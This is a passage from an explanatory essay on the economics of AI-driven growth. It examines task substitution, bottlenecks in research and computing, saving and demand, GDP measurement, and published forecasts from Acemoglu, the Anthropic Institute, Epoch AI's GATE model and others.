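The six years also reflect a very fast start, because the simulation follows recent trends in AI progress. Computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and Davidson and colleagues say that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for the same performance by about two thirds a year. Together these trends increase effective computing power about tenfold a year. The researchers also note that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the same point.

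A more important assumption behind both the simulation and the 13% threshold is that the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is exactly 1, so no task can become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and consider bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI.

If σ is below 1, the f in the condition is AI's share of spending on work, and this share shrinks as AI labour becomes plentiful. Suppose AI does 13% of tasks in every sector and σ is 0.5. If AI labour grows tenfold and AI takes over no new tasks, its share of spending falls to about 1.5%, and the sum in the condition falls from 1 to 0.11, so growth slows instead of accelerating.

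AI could keep its share of spending at 13% by taking over more tasks. The next table shows how many it would have to do, assuming that at the start it does as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs.

| AI labour compared with the start | Tasks AI must do if σ = 0.5 | Tasks AI must do if σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 13% | 13% |
| 10 times | 33% | 43% |
| 100 times | 61% | 79% |
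| 1,000 times | 83% | 95% |

Davidson and colleagues show that superexponential growth is still possible if automation advances quickly enough. But if recent computing trends continue, AI labour could grow a thousandfold in about three years, so AI's share of tasks would have to rise from 13% to between 83% and 95% in the same time. The 13% threshold is therefore a poor guide to when growth will take off. It describes an economy in which more of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another.

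*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds both requirements into a model of AI research. A 1% advance in technology lets each unit of computing do η% more research and shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do by μ%. People can then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the amount of research they can support by μ/(1−σ)%, according to the earlier formula for concentrated labour. In the long run research effort grows at the slower of these two rates, so a higher η cannot make up for a μ that is too low. If σ is 0.5 and β and λ are both 1, η has to exceed 1 and μ has to exceed 0.5 for progress to keep accelerating.

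### What a brilliant AI cannot speed up

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones studies the human share of research more closely. He models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, which include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI. The laboratory's tasks are complements, with σ at 0.5 in his main examples, and machines receive a third of the budget.

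Suppose the machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do. The laboratory then moves all its money to the remaining tasks, and progress speeds up by a factor of

(1/(1 − 1/3))^2 = 2.25

The exponent was 1 in the earlier formula for unlimited automation with the same σ. It is 2 here because the money saved on machines pays for more human researchers. If AI can do only half of the machines' tasks, and the rest need equipment such as telescopes and reactors, the factor is 1.44.

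AI achieves much more when it takes over work from people.

| Share of human research tasks AI takes over | Fastest possible progress (today = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |

These are upper limits for infinitely productive machines. To make research ten times faster, AI has to take over at least about half of the human tasks, however productive it is. If it took over 60%, the machines would also have to be about 100 times as productive as now, and at 80%, about ten times. Even taking over every task would speed up progress by only 2.25 times if machines did half of all tasks at the start and did the rest just as cost-effectively.

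The value of σ comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, whose typical estimate across hundreds of scientific and technological fields was about 0.5. The study examined how much a team's results depend on each of its members, so applying the estimate to people and machines is only a reasonable guess. Jones also cites experience with computers, which have sped up calculation enormously without speeding up economics nearly as much.

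The limits will vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the tasks are cognitive, and AI could speed up progress enormously. The speedup would be more limited in drug development, which requires trials, and in particle physics, which requires building detectors. Benjamin Jones expects bottlenecks again when advances across fields combine into economic growth, because slower fields hold back the total.

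His factors describe how much faster progress is at first. If research effort rises to ten times what it would otherwise have been and stays there, TFP growth initially goes from 1% to 10% a year. With β at 3.1, that tenfold advantage in growth falls below sixfold by the time technology is 20% ahead of its old path. In the long run, technology is about twice as advanced as it would have been and grows at its old rate. Growth keeps accelerating only if better technology keeps adding to research effort, which is the loop in Davidson and colleagues' condition.

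### Computing power for experiments

AI research looks like the easiest field to automate, since most of it happens on computers. A developer with an AI system that can do this research can run many copies of it, have them improve the algorithms, and use the better algorithms to run more copies on the same chips. But the copies also need computing power to test their ideas, and software research alone cannot produce more chips.

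Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how well researchers can replace computing power in this work. In their model, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two:

- If σ is above 1, progress in software can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips when λ is greater than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by researchers' share of research costs has to be greater than β.
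- If σ is below 1, software progress accelerates only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Human researchers could then sustain the acceleration without any AI, and Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

The first condition may well hold. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports estimates of λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The question is therefore whether σ is above or below 1.

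Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they measured how far the companies shifted from staff to chips. Their estimate was 2.58, which implies that the two are easy substitutes.

A second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages as the models grew. Under this assumption, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

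Neither estimate is convincing. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training its models. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate has better data. But if its assumptions were right, accounting for the size of the companies' training runs should not have changed the result, and it changed it completely.

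Evidence on how large experiments have to be would be more useful. If researchers can learn what they need from runs at a fixed fraction of the largest model's size, such as a thousandth, each experiment will still take more compute as models grow, unless small runs of a fixed size remain sufficient. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes that nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

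A shortage of computing for experiments would matter less to the whole economy than to a single AI company, because companies can buy more chips as output grows and hardware researchers can design better ones. If we drop the software term from Davidson and colleagues' condition, the threshold for automation in all other sectors rises only from 13% to 15%. But growth would then have to wait for chip factories and power stations to be built, so six years would be far too short.

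Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback loop in AI research is now. They measure AI systems with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more staff or computing power if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

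They describe this as a rough calculation, and reported speed-ups are a weak measure of research output. The effect also seems to be growing, so the loop could soon become strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues point out that, even then, AI could improve rapidly at the narrow kinds of problem that come up in AI research without improving as much at the broader tasks that make up most of the economy.

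### A small effect by 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute on the economy, finds that faster research adds very little to growth by 2030. In its most extreme scenario, AI raises GDP by 32% compared with an economy without it, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger. Korinek is also one of the four economists behind the 13% threshold, so the difference between the two results comes from their assumptions.

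The model ties research spending to GDP, so a 32% gain in GDP raises research effort by 32%. This raises the growth rate of ideas from about 1.7% a year to at most 2.2%. These figures measure ideas by their effect on labour's productivity, so they are larger than the figures for TFP. If research effort stayed 32% higher permanently, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10% larger, but most of this gain would take decades to arrive, and the scenario ends in 2030.

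Rising wages also weaken the loop. When output grows, researchers' pay grows too, so 1% more spending buys less than 1% more research. Korinek and colleagues calculate that 1% more spending on research eventually raises TFP by 0.21%, compared with 0.32% in Erdil and Besiroglu's condition. The 0.32% figure is right if AI systems do the research at a constant price, and the 0.21% figure is right if people still do most of it.

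The model also leaves out any effect of new ideas on automation. They make people more productive, but each scenario sets in advance how fast AI takes over tasks. In the extreme scenario, AI does about 27% of the economy's labour tasks without people by 2030. This is twice Davidson and colleagues' threshold, but the tasks in this model are complements, and research does not improve AI.

Korinek and colleagues say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. The estimate is convincing for ordinary research, where even a large increase in effort takes decades to produce its full benefit. But it isn't evidence against a rapid acceleration in AI research, because the scenarios' assumptions about what AI can do by 2030 already include any such acceleration.

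## Demand, saving and what GDP measures

An economy reaches its von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which its capital can reproduce itself, only if people reinvest everything and consume nothing. Actual growth would be slower, and measured GDP growth would also depend on who earns the income, what they buy and how statisticians add up those purchases.

### How much people save

The baseline calculation fixed saving at 20% of output. But if savings earned 80% a year instead of 8%, people would have good reason to save more. The standard rule for how far-sighted people respond is

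growth of consumption = (r − ρ) / η

where r is the return on savings after wear, and ρ is impatience, the yearly rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. The last term, η, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A person whose consumption doubles values one more unit half as much as before if η is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and a sixteenth as much if it is 4.

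The rule comes from comparing consuming one unit now with saving it for a year. Saving earns r. But people value next year's unit less, by ρ because they have to wait for it, and by η times the growth of consumption because they will be richer. While r exceeds the sum of these two losses, people save more and their consumption grows faster, until r = ρ + η × growth, which rearranges to the rule.

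A return of 80% is close to the von Neumann rate for a fully automated American industry with plants running day and night. The table sets impatience at 2% and assumes that output is proportional to capital, so output and consumption grow together. The rates compound continuously.

| η | Rate | Growth over twelve months | Years to double | Share of output saved, after replacing worn-out capital |
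|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 118% | 0.9 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 48% | 1.8 | 49% |
| 4 | 0.195 | 22% | 3.6 | 24% |

Economists use values of η throughout this range. An η of 1 is hard to believe here, because people who now consume about 80% of output would have to cut back to less than 3% when the boom began. With η at 4, growth would fall short of the 30% threshold even though the factories could more than double output every year. Impatience matters much less at such high returns. If people feared a 10% chance each year of losing their savings to war or confiscation, ρ would rise to 12%, but the growth rate with η at 2 would fall only from 0.39 to 0.34.

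The rule also changes the results for the example economy. When an AI worker costs one year of a person's output, capital earns about 28% a year after depreciation. With saving fixed at 20% of output, the economy grew by only 1.6% a year. Under the rule, people would save 55% and the economy would grow by 13% if η is 2, and they would save 35% and it would grow by 6.5% if η is 4. So a forecast that assumes a fixed saving rate can be too low. But the rule describes people who own wealth and plan far ahead, and many households do neither.

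### Who would buy the output?

A common objection to forecasts of fast growth is that machines don't buy what they produce. The economist Alex Imas illustrates this in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants ten fish and ten coconuts a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, so demand is only 200 units a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

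Imas turns this into a small model. People buy a basic amount B whatever their income, and they spend a share m of each unit of income on top of that. If firms produce only what consumers buy, output is

Y = B / (1 − m)

In this example, workers spend 90% of each extra unit of income and owners spend 20%. With a labour share of 60%, the share of extra income spent across the economy (m) is 0.62. Basic purchases (B) of 38 then give output, B/(1 − m), of 100. If AI cuts the labour share to 5%, m drops to 0.235. If it also cuts prices by 30%, basic purchases rise only to 40, because people already have most of what they want. Output falls to about 52 for lack of customers.

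Imas doubts that this would happen, partly because the labour share would have to fall a long way first, but with these numbers it only has to drop below 57% for output to shrink. If cheaper goods raised B to 60, the threshold would be 29%, and if they raised it above 80, output would grow even if workers earned nothing. The result depends mainly on how much more people buy when prices fall. Experience suggests that the example is too pessimistic. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, observes that the American labour share was falling rapidly even before the AI boom, and output kept growing.

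Firms might still automate more than is good for them collectively. Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that a firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings but bears only part of the resulting loss of customers. With ten equal firms, it bears a tenth. In the basic version of their model, a tax equal to the other nine tenths of the loss would correct the problem. Better AI makes the problem worse, because a firm that automates can also take customers from its rivals, although the industry sells no more in total. That last result depends on the assumption that total spending is determined by workers' income and not by output, so owners' higher profits don't lead to more purchases.

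### Investment is also demand

Owners who already consume as much as they want can still spend on machines, buildings and AI workers. This spending is demand just as much as spending on food is, but the simple version of Imas's model leaves it out by setting investment to zero.

In a second version, Imas adds investment, which starts at 15% of output. After the same collapse in wages, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep production at 100. If firms kept investing only 15% of output, production would fall to about 37. Imas considers investment of more than half of output unrealistic unless there are many more profitable projects than today.

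An economy that can build AI workers cheaply has a high return on investment. With a return of 80% and η at 2, the consumption rule predicts that people in such a boom would choose to invest about half of output, a share that looks impossible in a model of a slump. In the example economy, investing 53 of the 100 units would increase the capital stock by about 13% in the first year.

The large technology companies' investment in AI has so far added to demand, but Krugman argues that it is crowding out house building and investment in manufacturing. If the economy were short of demand, idle workers and factories could have met the AI companies' orders without taking anything from other sectors. The United States in 2026 therefore doesn't seem to have the shortage that the objection predicts, although this also means that part of the AI investment has replaced other demand.

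Savings turn into investment only if interest rates are low enough for firms to want to borrow. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) find in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* that automation can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn, but that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom with looser policy. According to a column about the model, investment drives the boom at first and consumption follows. Workers eventually consume more than before, because output grows by more than their share of it shrinks. AI also worsens the short-run trade-off between inflation and employment, which makes the central bank's task harder.

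Imas worries about a floor below which interest rates cannot fall. That floor is a danger when returns on investment are low. If AI workers returned 80% a year, firms would compete for savings and interest rates would be high. A slump is more likely if AI can replace many workers but cannot make large new investments profitable.

### When innovators run out of customers

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) makes a stronger version of the objection in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper published in October by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The paper accepts that owners invest, but argues that a rising investment share is itself the problem, because it could leave AI innovators with a shrinking consumer market.

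The BIS had described the model in June, in its *Annual Economic Report 2026*, based on an earlier draft. In the model, AI capital can take over a rising share of tasks, and the population consists of workers, who spend most of their income, and capital owners, who spend a smaller share of theirs. A firm has to pay for an innovation before it can automate another task, and it does so only if it expects future profits to cover the cost. As automation moves income from wages into further investment, firms foresee weaker sales to consumers, and at some point they no longer expect the next innovation to be profitable. Automation then stalls, even though the technology could automate more tasks.

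| BIS scenario | Output growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Highest of the four, together with the next scenario |
| Bounded productivity gain | Rises by a constant margin | Falls less than in the two scenarios below |
| Transformative AI | Keeps rising | Falls towards zero |
| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI |

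For innovation to stop, consumer spending has to fall relative to the cost of innovating. A fall in consumption's share of output is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose output is 100, consumption is 80, and a new product would capture 1% of consumer spending for ten years at a 10% profit margin. It would earn 0.08 a year, or 0.8 in total, so a firm would pay up to 0.8 to develop it. If consumption fell to 50 while output stayed at 100, the product would be worth only 0.5. But if output doubled to 200 while consumption's share fell to 50%, consumers would spend 100 and the product would be worth 1.0. Spending could still fall relative to the cost of innovating if new ideas get harder to find and each innovation costs more than the last.

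Innovating firms can also sell to other businesses. A firm that designs better robots or chips does this, so its market grows as the investment share rises. How much innovation depends on consumer spending is an input to the model, and the BIS produced its four scenarios by varying this input and the scope of automation. The BIS lists this input among the unknowns, along with how fast competition will erode AI companies' margins and how fast their products will become obsolete. The demand bottleneck is a coherent possibility, but nothing published so far shows that it is likely.

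Growth can continue on investment alone only if firms expect that someone will want what the new capital produces. A maker of robots for steel mills needs mills that have orders, and those orders must eventually lead to something people want. Owners of capital could want to consume more later in life, or to fund projects with no natural limit, such as space travel, medical research, monuments or armaments. If they wanted none of these, they would have no reason to keep investing, and growth would stop.

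Even well-founded expectations can go unmet for a time. The BIS compares the AI boom with the canal, railway, electrification and dotcom booms. Each followed a breakthrough, attracted more capital than the returns could justify and ended in a recession. A similar bust could delay the forecast growth by several years without changing what the technology eventually makes possible.

Governments could also keep consumption up. Imas favours a public investment fund that pays everyone a dividend, as Alaska's does, and gives them shares they cannot sell. This would protect the consumer market that Rungcharoenkitkul worries about. But if people spent most of the dividends, less output would be left to reinvest and growth would be slower.

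### Automation that lowers saving

Automation could also shrink an economy by leaving it with too little saving, the opposite of what happens on Imas's island. Imas discusses *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which people work and save when young and live off their savings when old. Programmers write code, which lasts longer as technology improves. At first this makes programmers more valuable, so wages and saving rise. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. Programmers then move into jobs that machines cannot do, which lowers wages there too. Young people then earn and save less, so the next generation has less capital.

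In one simulation, people save a fifth of their wages and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from 0 to 70%. National income rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The capital stock shrinks by 65% and wages fall by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Each period lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to react.

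The result depends on who saves. If workers in the example economy did all the saving, they would have to save a third of their wages to provide the usual 20 units. If their share of income then fell to 10%, saving would be about 3% of output, which would not quite replace the capital that wears out, even with AI workers at a tenth of a year's output. The baseline's growth of 21% a year therefore requires owners to reinvest a good part of their profits. Under the consumption rule they would, because their returns would be very high, but in Benzell and colleagues' model old people sell their assets and spend the money.

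*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) reports an even larger loss. When automation in its model rises from zero to 25%, productivity improves by 4.6%, yet output falls by 12% and consumption by 26%. Automated equipment wears out faster, so replacing worn-out equipment takes 22% of output instead of 11%. But most of the fall in output comes from an 18% drop in labour input. The published figures fit a Cobb–Douglas function with an exponent of 0.36 on capital, so output would have barely changed if labour input had stayed the same. The model is a useful warning about equipment that wears out quickly, but its loss of output depends on displaced labour not finding equally productive work elsewhere.

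### Services people want from other people

As goods get cheaper, people may spend more of their money on things they want from a human being, such as care, teaching, live performance or handmade furniture. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Coyle (2026) predicts that value will shift to human relationships and trust. This shift would weaken the demand objection, since the money would go to workers who spend it. It would also slow growth, because people can work only a limited number of hours.

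The size of the effect depends on how readily people accept more machine-made goods in place of human services. Suppose human services start at 10% of spending and their quantity stays the same.

| Elasticity between human services and machine-made goods | Human services' share of spending once machine-made goods rise tenfold | Share once they rise a hundredfold | Total consumption after the hundredfold rise (start = 1) |
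|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 53% | 92% | 9 |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 63 |
| 2 | 3% | 1% | 83 |

An elasticity above 1 fits Restrepo's view that growth can continue without more human work, while an elasticity below 1 fits Thompson and colleagues' worry about nurses and performers.

There is little evidence on which is right. Coyle notes that electricity generation is only about 2% of British GDP and printing about 0.5%, although both technologies transformed the economy. These figures show spending moving away from what has become cheap, as in Baumol's cost disease, but not that it moves to human company. Today's spending on labour is also weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti assumed that about a third of American GDP is spent on work that people could not do remotely. That third includes the work of welders and lorry drivers, whom most customers never meet and would not mind seeing replaced by machines.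 The part spent on human contact for its own sake must therefore be smaller, though it could still grow a great deal in a richer society.

Erdil and Besiroglu address a related objection. Adding AI workers does not add consumers, so each person would have to consume far more, and finding uses for the extra output may be harder than supplying the same goods to a larger population. They see some truth in this and think it would make explosive growth significantly harder if AI could not speed up research. But they point out that rich people already consume far more than everyone else, and that in most countries, raising the average person's consumption to the level of the wealthiest would increase GDP by orders of magnitude without new technology.

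That argument is a good answer to the claim that people would soon run out of things to want. At 30% growth a year, a hundredfold increase would take almost 18 years. The argument is less convincing for human services, because rich households spend some of their money on nannies, private tutors and personal lawyers, and not everyone can employ several other people. Everyone could live as the wealthiest do now only if machines took over most of that work and people were content with the machines.

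### How GDP adds up different goods

Statisticians cannot add reports to hours of nursing, so they weight each product by what people spend on it. Real GDP growth is roughly the average of all sectors' output growth, weighted by each sector's share of spending.

Suppose people spend 10 a year on AI-written reports and 90 on nursing care. Every year the number of reports doubles and their price falls by 60%, so spending on them falls by 20%. The amount and price of care stay the same. Because the number of reports grows by 100% a year, measured growth in any year equals reports' share of total spending the year before.

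| Years from the start | Number of reports (start = 1) | Reports' share of spending, and GDP growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 8.2% |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% |
| 9 | 512 | 1.5% |

After ten years, people have 1,024 times as many reports, and measured GDP has risen by 57%. The economy would be 103 times larger if measured at the original prices, but only 1.2% larger at the final prices. Statisticians update the prices regularly because the original ones would give enormous weight to reports that people now buy for almost nothing.

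The same arithmetic can be used to check growth forecasts. Coyle cites an extreme scenario from Anthropic in which GDP grows by 15.4% a year. If the fast-growing sectors received 20% of spending and nothing else grew, their output would have to rise by 77% in a year. To repeat this the next year, they would have to keep their 20% share, so people would have to buy enough extra to offset the falling prices. If the number of reports tripled each year instead of doubling, spending on them would rise by 20% a year and measured growth would speed up.

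Imas notes that the real price of light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, and takes this as evidence that people eventually have enough of a product. A reader of the essay replied that each person now uses about 13,000 times as much light. If both figures are right, people spend about a third as much on light, in real terms, as they used to. People wanted much more light than they used to have, but its share of GDP still fell.

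AI services that firms use to make other products count towards GDP only through the value of the final product. GDP also includes new robots and data centres, even if households consume no more than before, so forecasts of living standards should look at consumption as well as GDP.

GDP excludes free goods because they have no price. If people stop paying translators and use a free AI system instead, recorded output falls until the translators find other work, even though people have as much translation as before. GDP also understates the benefit of new goods. If a family would have paid 300 for an AI tutor but gets one for 20, the purchase adds 20 to GDP, and the other 280 of benefit goes unrecorded. For this reason, Imas warns against judging people's welfare by growth figures. GDP could fall while most people became better off, or rise quickly while those who had lost their wages became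 poorer.

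## How to check a growth forecast

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) lists forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade, ranging from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. By 2035, the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts adds up to almost a quadrillion dollars of American output. Most of this gap comes from a few assumptions, which readers can usually find and replace with their own.

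### Seven questions

1. Is the forecast about a level or a rate? If AI makes the economy 50% larger over ten years, growth is 4.1 points a year higher for that decade and then returns to normal. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example. It raised productivity growth only until everybody had one.
2. Which tasks does AI take over, and how much do people spend on them now? A forecast limited to office work leaves out more than a third of what the United States spends on labour.
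3. By when? In American private business since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year, on Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate.
4. How easily can plentiful tasks make up for scarce ones? The elasticity of substitution (σ) matters most if AI multiplies the output of some tasks many times over.
5. Which inputs stay fixed, and who pays for the rest? To grow at a steady rate, an economy has to invest a share of output equal to (growth + wear) × capital ÷ output. With capital at three times output and 5% wear, growth of 10% a year takes 45% of output. Growth of 30% takes 105%, which is impossible unless AI reduces the capital needed per unit of output, as very cheap AI workers would.
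6. Does faster research feed back into growth, and how soon? Ordinary research takes decades to pay off in full, but research that improves AI itself could work much faster.
7. Who buys the output, and how does GDP count it? Products that become very cheap soon have little weight in measured growth.

Some forecasts are inconsistent with their own inputs. After American GDP figures for the second quarter of 2026 came out, Cathie Wood of the investment firm ARK Invest predicted that real growth would probably reach double digits, because the number of tokens AI systems process had risen 25-fold in a year. Xi Chunying (2026), writing for the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that ARK's model assumes productivity growth of 5% to 7% and labour growth of about 1%. Real GDP growth is the sum of the two, so the model's inputs give 6% to 8%. Xi considers even that too high, since American productivity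 growth reached only about 3% in the internet boom. Processing more tokens also need not raise output, because tokens are an input, like the optical fibre that telephone companies laid around 2000 and left unused for years.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low forecast in 2024. It uses a result called Hulten's theorem: when a task gets cheaper, TFP rises by the percentage saved multiplied by the task's share of GDP. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists Acemoglu's inputs:

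0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

Tasks that AI could do make up 20% of GDP, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of them, or 4.6% of GDP. AI saves 27% of the labour cost of the tasks it is used for. Labour is 53.5% of the total cost of those tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14.4%. Saving 14.4% on 4.6% of GDP raises TFP by 0.66% over ten years, or 0.07% a year.

Also in 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got a gain ten times as large. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs one at a time shows where the difference comes from.

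| Inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| All of Acemoglu's | 0.66% |
| AI could do 60% of GDP's tasks instead of 20% | 2.0% |
| Also, half of those tasks are worth automating instead of 23% | 4.3% |
| Also, AI saves 40% of labour costs instead of 27% | 6.4% |
| Also, labour is 57% of costs (all of Aghion and Bunel's) | 6.8% |

The first two changes, which concern how much work AI does, account for about four fifths of the gap in proportional terms. Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and his 27% from early experiments with AI writing and customer-service assistants.

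Korinek and colleagues give more recent figures in the model of the economy that the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026. They estimate that by mid-2026 AI could do 14% of the economy's labour tasks and people were using it for about 10% of that work, with a productivity gain of 35% to 57% each time. Multiplying these figures in the same way gives a TFP gain of 0.25% to 0.4% so far. That is about half of what Acemoglu expected over a decade, although the two sets of inputs don't measure exactly the same things.

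Acemoglu, Aghion and Bunel all forecast the level of productivity. In an economy with a labour share of 0.6, a 6.8% rise in TFP eventually raises output by about 12%, once investors have added the matching capital. The formula is unlikely to produce fast growth with any plausible inputs. Even if firms used AI for every task and saved 40% of labour costs, TFP would rise by 23% and output by about 41%, or 3.5% a year for ten years.

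Hulten's theorem is a good approximation for small cost savings but a poor one for an AI worker that costs a tenth as much as a person, because firms would change how much of each task they do. The formula also leaves out research and any growth after the ten years. Acemoglu's result is therefore a reasonable estimate of what assistants like those of 2023 could add, but it is of little use for estimating the effect of copies that can do whole jobs.

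### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek and colleagues offer three scenarios for 2030 and attach no probabilities to them. In these scenarios, AI affects only cognitive work, which employs 62% of American workers, and σ is 0.5. Capital is in limited supply, and investors provide 3% more of it for every 1% rise in its return before depreciation.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
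| Labour tasks AI could do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Labour tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
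| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

Compared with a world without AI, the extreme scenario ends with higher GDP, 11.5% lower wages for office workers and 34% higher wages in all other jobs. Total labour income is almost unchanged, so nearly all of the gain goes to owners of capital.

Changing one input at a time helps show what drives the 15% growth. If every displaced worker found a new job immediately, output in the model's extreme scenario would be 43% above the path without AI, instead of 32%. The table starts from that figure.

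| Change to the extreme scenario, with everybody employed | Output above the path without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| σ is 0.3 | 42% |
| σ is 0.9 | 48% |
| AI's productivity gain per task is 57%, as in the substantial scenario | 35% |
| AI does 12% of tasks, as in the substantial scenario | 14% |
| Investors supply no extra capital | 4% |
| Investors supply any amount at today's return | 58% |

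The elasticity that economists argue about most makes little difference here, because AI only roughly doubles productivity on each task. The number of tasks and the supply of capital matter far more.

The move to the higher level produces a high growth rate because it happens quickly. The model assumes that AI's abilities and their use both follow S-shaped curves, and the share of tasks done with AI rises from 17% to 30% in the year before January 2030. If the curves continued, the share would rise another 12 points the next year, then 9, then 5, as less cognitive work was left for AI. The 15% is therefore close to the peak of a transition, not a new normal rate. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 mainly because they leave out advances in robotics, which could extend AI to physical work.

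The extra capital is the least plausible part. In the model, capital is 3.5 times annual output, so if American output was 100 a year in mid-2026, capital was 350. Without AI, capital would reach about 375 by 2030. In the extreme scenario it is 56% higher, or about 587. Reaching that level would take about 310 units of investment, 237 to add capital and roughly 75 to replace what wears out, while total output over those three and a half years is only about 400. Americans would have to invest more than three quarters of everything they produced, or foreigners would have to pay for much of it. Korinek and colleagues allow for foreign money, and acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would support. They justify this by noting that computing is financed on a world market and that companies can build data centres in a year or two.

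The model ignores the risk that unemployment reduces spending, so it is also optimistic about demand. Its treatment of research probably understates growth, but only slightly before 2030. The substantial scenario, with growth of 5.4%, requires much less saving and is easier to believe.

### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025) describes an Epoch AI model that calculates the pace of automation instead of assuming it. Investment buys chips and better software, which allow AI to do more tasks. This automation raises output, part of which pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding capital quickly costs extra, and users can add a fixed resource such as land to the model.

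*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth in the model can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and exceeds 30% once it can do 50% to 70%. The standard setting for σ is about 0.6. The paper then adds three obstacles: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who never move to new tasks. With these obstacles, growth is still 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks.

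The model's near-term predictions are much too high. With standard settings it predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Its optimal AI investment for 2025 is $25 trillion, more than 60 times what the five largest American technology companies spent on capital that year. Accounting for investors' uncertainty and for research benefits they don't capture lowers the optimal amount only from 24% of world output to about 15%.

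Potlogea and Ho suggest that the world may be investing too little, but also that the GATE model may be wrong in ways investors can see. The second explanation deserves more weight, because the model's planner never has to find customers, raise money from doubtful lenders or persuade firms to reorganise, and the model has no separate obstacle for physical work that needs robots. GATE is useful for showing that growth could speed up long before full automation, but its dates are not usable as forecasts.

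### What double-digit growth requires

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline. They are responding to people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has suggested 10% to 15%. In their view, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold together:

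1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending a lot on what AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

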